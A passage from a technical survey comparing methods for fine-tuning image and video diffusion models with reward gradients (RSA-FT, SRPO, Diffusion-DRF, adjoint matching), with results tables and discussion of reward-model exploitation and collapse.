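Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to existing reward-gradient methods without retuning them. They trained on HPSv2 for 2,500 updates with 32 images each. The table gives the scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, known as HPD. The last column is the change in PickScore, the held-out reward, divided by the change in HPSv2.1, both relative to the base model.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | PickScore gained per point of HPSv2.1 |
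|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.04 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.08 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | −0.25 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.12 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.12 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.13 |

AlignProp alone raised the training reward but lowered the held-out reward, the usual sign of hacking. With RSA-FT, both rewards rose. Under the preference formula, the PickScore values imply that people would choose AlignProp's image over the base model's 42% of the time without RSA-FT and 73% with it. ImageReward, which uses a different type of network, rose from 0.03 to 0.53.

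The improvement probably has another cause besides reduced hacking. A remedy that only stopped hacking would mainly raise the held-out reward, but adding RSA-FT raised the training reward by a further 7.1 points, after AlignProp alone had gained only 1.4. AlignProp reached 34.0 on HPSv2.1 in the two-hour comparison by Wu and colleagues, so the run without RSA-FT seems to have trained badly. RSA-FT may have repaired unstable optimization more than it reduced exploitation.

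ReFL already trained well without RSA-FT, and adding it raised PickScore by only 0.17. ReFL also beat the RSA-FT versions of DRaFT-LV and AlignProp on both scores, so the choice of method mattered more than adding RSA-FT.

With AlignProp, either perturbation alone brought most of the benefit. Perturbing only the images raised HPSv2.1 from 25.12 to 30.98, and perturbing only the weights raised it to 31.56. These scores come from a separate table with a slightly different AlignProp baseline. With DRaFT-LV, perturbing only the images brought less than a third of the full gain.

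Results on larger models are mixed. With ReFL on SDXL, RSA-FT raised PickScore from 22.66 to 23.08, compared with 22.56 for the base model. On Stable Diffusion 3, it raised PickScore from 22.37 to 22.41, close to the base model's 22.40. On FLUX.1-dev, the gain was 0.07.

Most of this evidence comes from other reward models. The human study had 17 raters, and Kim and Sim say it is too small for definitive conclusions. Some of their reported gains also don't match the scores beside them. For example, they list ReFL's rise from 34.95 to 35.81 as 0.69 instead of 0.86.

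RSA-FT can't rule out collapse either. The worst nearby score is still a fixed function of the image, so a model can maximize it by repeating one image. The experiments had no policy-gradient baseline, so they don't show whether RSA-FT gives reward gradients any advantage over a policy gradient at the same score.

### Scoring one image under two prompts

Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), from Shen and colleagues, tries to cancel the reward model's errors instead of smoothing them. Reward models based on CLIP compare a vector $f(x)$ for the image with a vector for the text. SRPO scores the same image under two versions of its prompt, one with words for a desired quality, such as "Realistic photo", and one with words for an undesired quality, such as "CG Render". With $C_1$ and $C_2$ as the two text vectors, the reward is the difference:

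$$r_{\text{SRPO}}(x) = f(x) \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$$

If a red tint raises the HPSv2.1 score by 2 points under both prompts, the difference between the two scores stays the same, so the gradient no longer favours red. But real improvements that raise both scores equally cancel too. SRPO therefore optimizes the chosen contrast rather than general quality, and errors that affect the score under only one prompt remain.

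SRPO also changes the gradient's path, through a technique called Direct-Align. It starts from a finished image $x_0$ and adds known noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$. It then removes most of that noise exactly and leaves only a small amount, $\Delta\sigma$, to the network:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - (\sigma_t - \Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

A perfect noise prediction would return the original image. Since the network handles only a small share of the noise, its errors have little effect, and the result is clean enough to score even when $x_t$ is mostly noise. The gradient passes through a single network call, so it can train early steps without a long product of Jacobians. A discount gives less weight to the late steps, where Shen and colleagues had found the most hacking.

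The SRPO paper tests its method on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated the results on 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt. The table shows the percentage of ratings that were "excellent".

| Model | H20 GPU-hours | HPSv2.1 | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 28.9 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 29.8 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
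| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 29.6 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 480 | 29.7 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align with the ordinary reward | 16 | 29.4 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 28.9 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which backpropagate through the reward model, reached nearly the same HPSv2.1 score as DanceGRPO, which uses a policy gradient, so their ratings allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. All three had a lower overall rating than the base model, and DanceGRPO's was not the highest of the three. Its images often looked too glossy, with bright outlines around objects. The gains in HPSv2.1 score were small, and with 500 prompts, differences of one or two percentage points could be chance. Still, there is no sign in these results that the policy gradient's extra computation produced better images.

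SRPO used a third of ReFL's GPU-hours. Its HPSv2.1 score did not rise, as one would expect if most of the other methods' gains were common to both prompts. Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did no better than DanceGRPO, so the contrast between prompts accounts for most of the improvement.

That improvement partly reflects a different goal. The contrast targeted realism, which the annotators also rated, while the other methods optimized ordinary HPSv2.1 scores. But adding words about realism to FLUX.1-dev's prompts was not enough to get the same effect, since SRPO's images still did better on 200 photo prompts.

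The method depends on words that the reward model has learned. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the HPSv2 training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. Because the LAION aesthetic predictor and its successors take no prompt, Shen and colleagues instead compare each image with a slightly noisy copy of itself. They report that this also reduced hacking.

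### A vision-language model as the reward

A more detailed reward may leave fewer errors to exploit. *Diffusion-DRF* fine-tunes the text-to-video model Wan2.1-1.3B with feedback from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen, general vision-language model that needs no preference data.

Before training, a language model turns each video caption into yes-or-no questions about three things: whether the video matches the text, whether the motion is physically plausible and whether the picture is free of visible faults. The vision-language model writes a reference answer to each question, followed by an explanation of about 50 tokens. The training set keeps only the 5,077 captions whose reference answers are all "yes". During training, the generator makes its own video $v$ for a caption. The loss is the average improbability of the reference answers, given that video:

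$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,k}\log p\left(y_{i,k} \mid v, q_i, y_{i,<k}\right)$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is token $k$ of the answer to question $q_i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. For questions about physics and picture quality, the vision-language model also receives a real video with the same caption. The gradient flows back through the vision-language model, the decoder and the last four of 25 denoising steps.

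Asking several kinds of question made the reward harder to exploit. The base model scored 53.0 on VBench-2.0, a video benchmark. Training on one kind of question lowered the score to between 51.8 and 52.5, training on any two kinds raised it slightly, and training on all three raised it to 55.4.

Another test inserted blur, noise or frozen frames into videos. These defects took up about 10% of each video's volume. They received 25% of the gradient when the reference answers included explanations, compared with 13% when the answers had none. The explanations evidently directed more of the gradient to visible faults, although most of it still fell elsewhere.

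The effect on diversity depends on the reward model. Backpropagation through PickScore cut the benchmark's diversity score from 58.6 to 29.5. VideoAlign, a reward model trained on people's preferences between videos, cut it to 52.4, while the vision-language model raised it to 64.4.

The experiments include a policy-gradient baseline. On 16 A100 GPUs, the reported models compare as follows:

| Method | Seconds per update | Best checkpoint | GPU-hours | VBench-2.0 |
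|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient, VideoAlign | 22.5 | update 500 | 50 | 53.6 |
| Reward gradient, vision-language model | 23.7 | update 1,500 | 158 | 55.4 |
| Flow-GRPO (policy gradient) | 75.0 | update 500 | 167 | 50.6 |

Each reward-gradient update took about a third as long as a Flow-GRPO update, but the vision-language reward kept improving the model for three times as many updates. Training therefore took nearly as long overall but produced a better result. Because the comparison is between complete methods rather than two gradients for the same reward, it can't show that the reward gradient itself caused less hacking. However, Flow-GRPO finished below the base model, which is evidence against the idea that a policy gradient is safe by default.

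The protection only delays collapse, which happens after about 3,000 updates. The gain also depends on having a real video for every caption. Without those videos, the score was 53.2, hardly different from the base model's. Human annotators compared the fine-tuned model only with the base model. They preferred the fine-tuned model in 29% of comparisons and the base model in 17%, and called the rest ties.

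### Building the base model into the objective

Even with a better reward, a model gets the highest average score by repeating the best image. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) changes the objective so that the optimum is the distribution from the earlier discussion of KL penalties, which is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\exp(r)$ with the penalty's weight absorbed into the scale of $r$. A policy gradient with a KL penalty on the final images has the same optimum, but adjoint matching uses reward gradients to approach it.

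Lee and colleagues show that the method amounts to regression. At each noisy latent, the network learns to output the base model's prediction plus a correction towards higher reward. Ignoring constants, the update is

$$\text{update} \propto \text{correction} - (\text{current prediction} - \text{base prediction})$$

Once the network differs from the base model by exactly the correction, the update is zero. Plain DRaFT instead keeps updating the network as long as the reward gradient is nonzero.

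The method finds the correction by generating an image with a noisy sampler, computing the reward gradient at the finished image and propagating it back through the denoising steps. The exact derivative would include the Jacobians of everything fine-tuning has added to the model. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the "lean adjoint" drops these terms and keeps only the Jacobians of the base model. The result is generally not the true gradient during training, but the optimum stays the same.

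This simplification might also help against adversarial directions. In Guo and colleagues' simulations of the data manifold, later denoising steps filtered the reward gradient less effectively when the network also trained on its own outputs. The lean adjoint always uses the frozen base model, so its filtering can't weaken in that way. This is an inference from the mathematics, not a measured result.

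The method also needs a particular amount of sampling noise. Suppose half the starting noise leads to images that score 1 and the other half leads to images that score 3. In the target distribution, the better images are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as common as the others, or 88% of the total. Fine-tuning can't change how often each starting noise comes up, so if the starting noise determines the image, the better images stay at 50%. The "memoryless" noise schedule adds so much noise during sampling that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise, so training can raise their share to 88%. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* derives a version for other noise schedules, but the guarantee covers the memoryless one.

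Adjoint matching has a defined optimum but is slower than DRaFT-1. With 50 sampling steps, DRaFT-1 runs the network about 50 times and differentiates one step. Adjoint matching also runs and differentiates the base model at every step, then trains the network on some or all of those steps. Counting these passes suggests that it needs three to six times as much computation per image as DRaFT-1. If it needed the same number of images, adjoint matching would still be several times as fast as DanceGRPO was on FLUX.1-dev.

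*Adjoint Matching* compares its method with DRaFT-1, which also uses reward gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how the method performs against a policy gradient. As with any KL penalty, the target distribution still favours images that exploit the reward model's errors. Adjoint matching protects against collapse and unnecessary drift, but exploits stay rare only if the reward model has few such errors or the reward scale is small enough.
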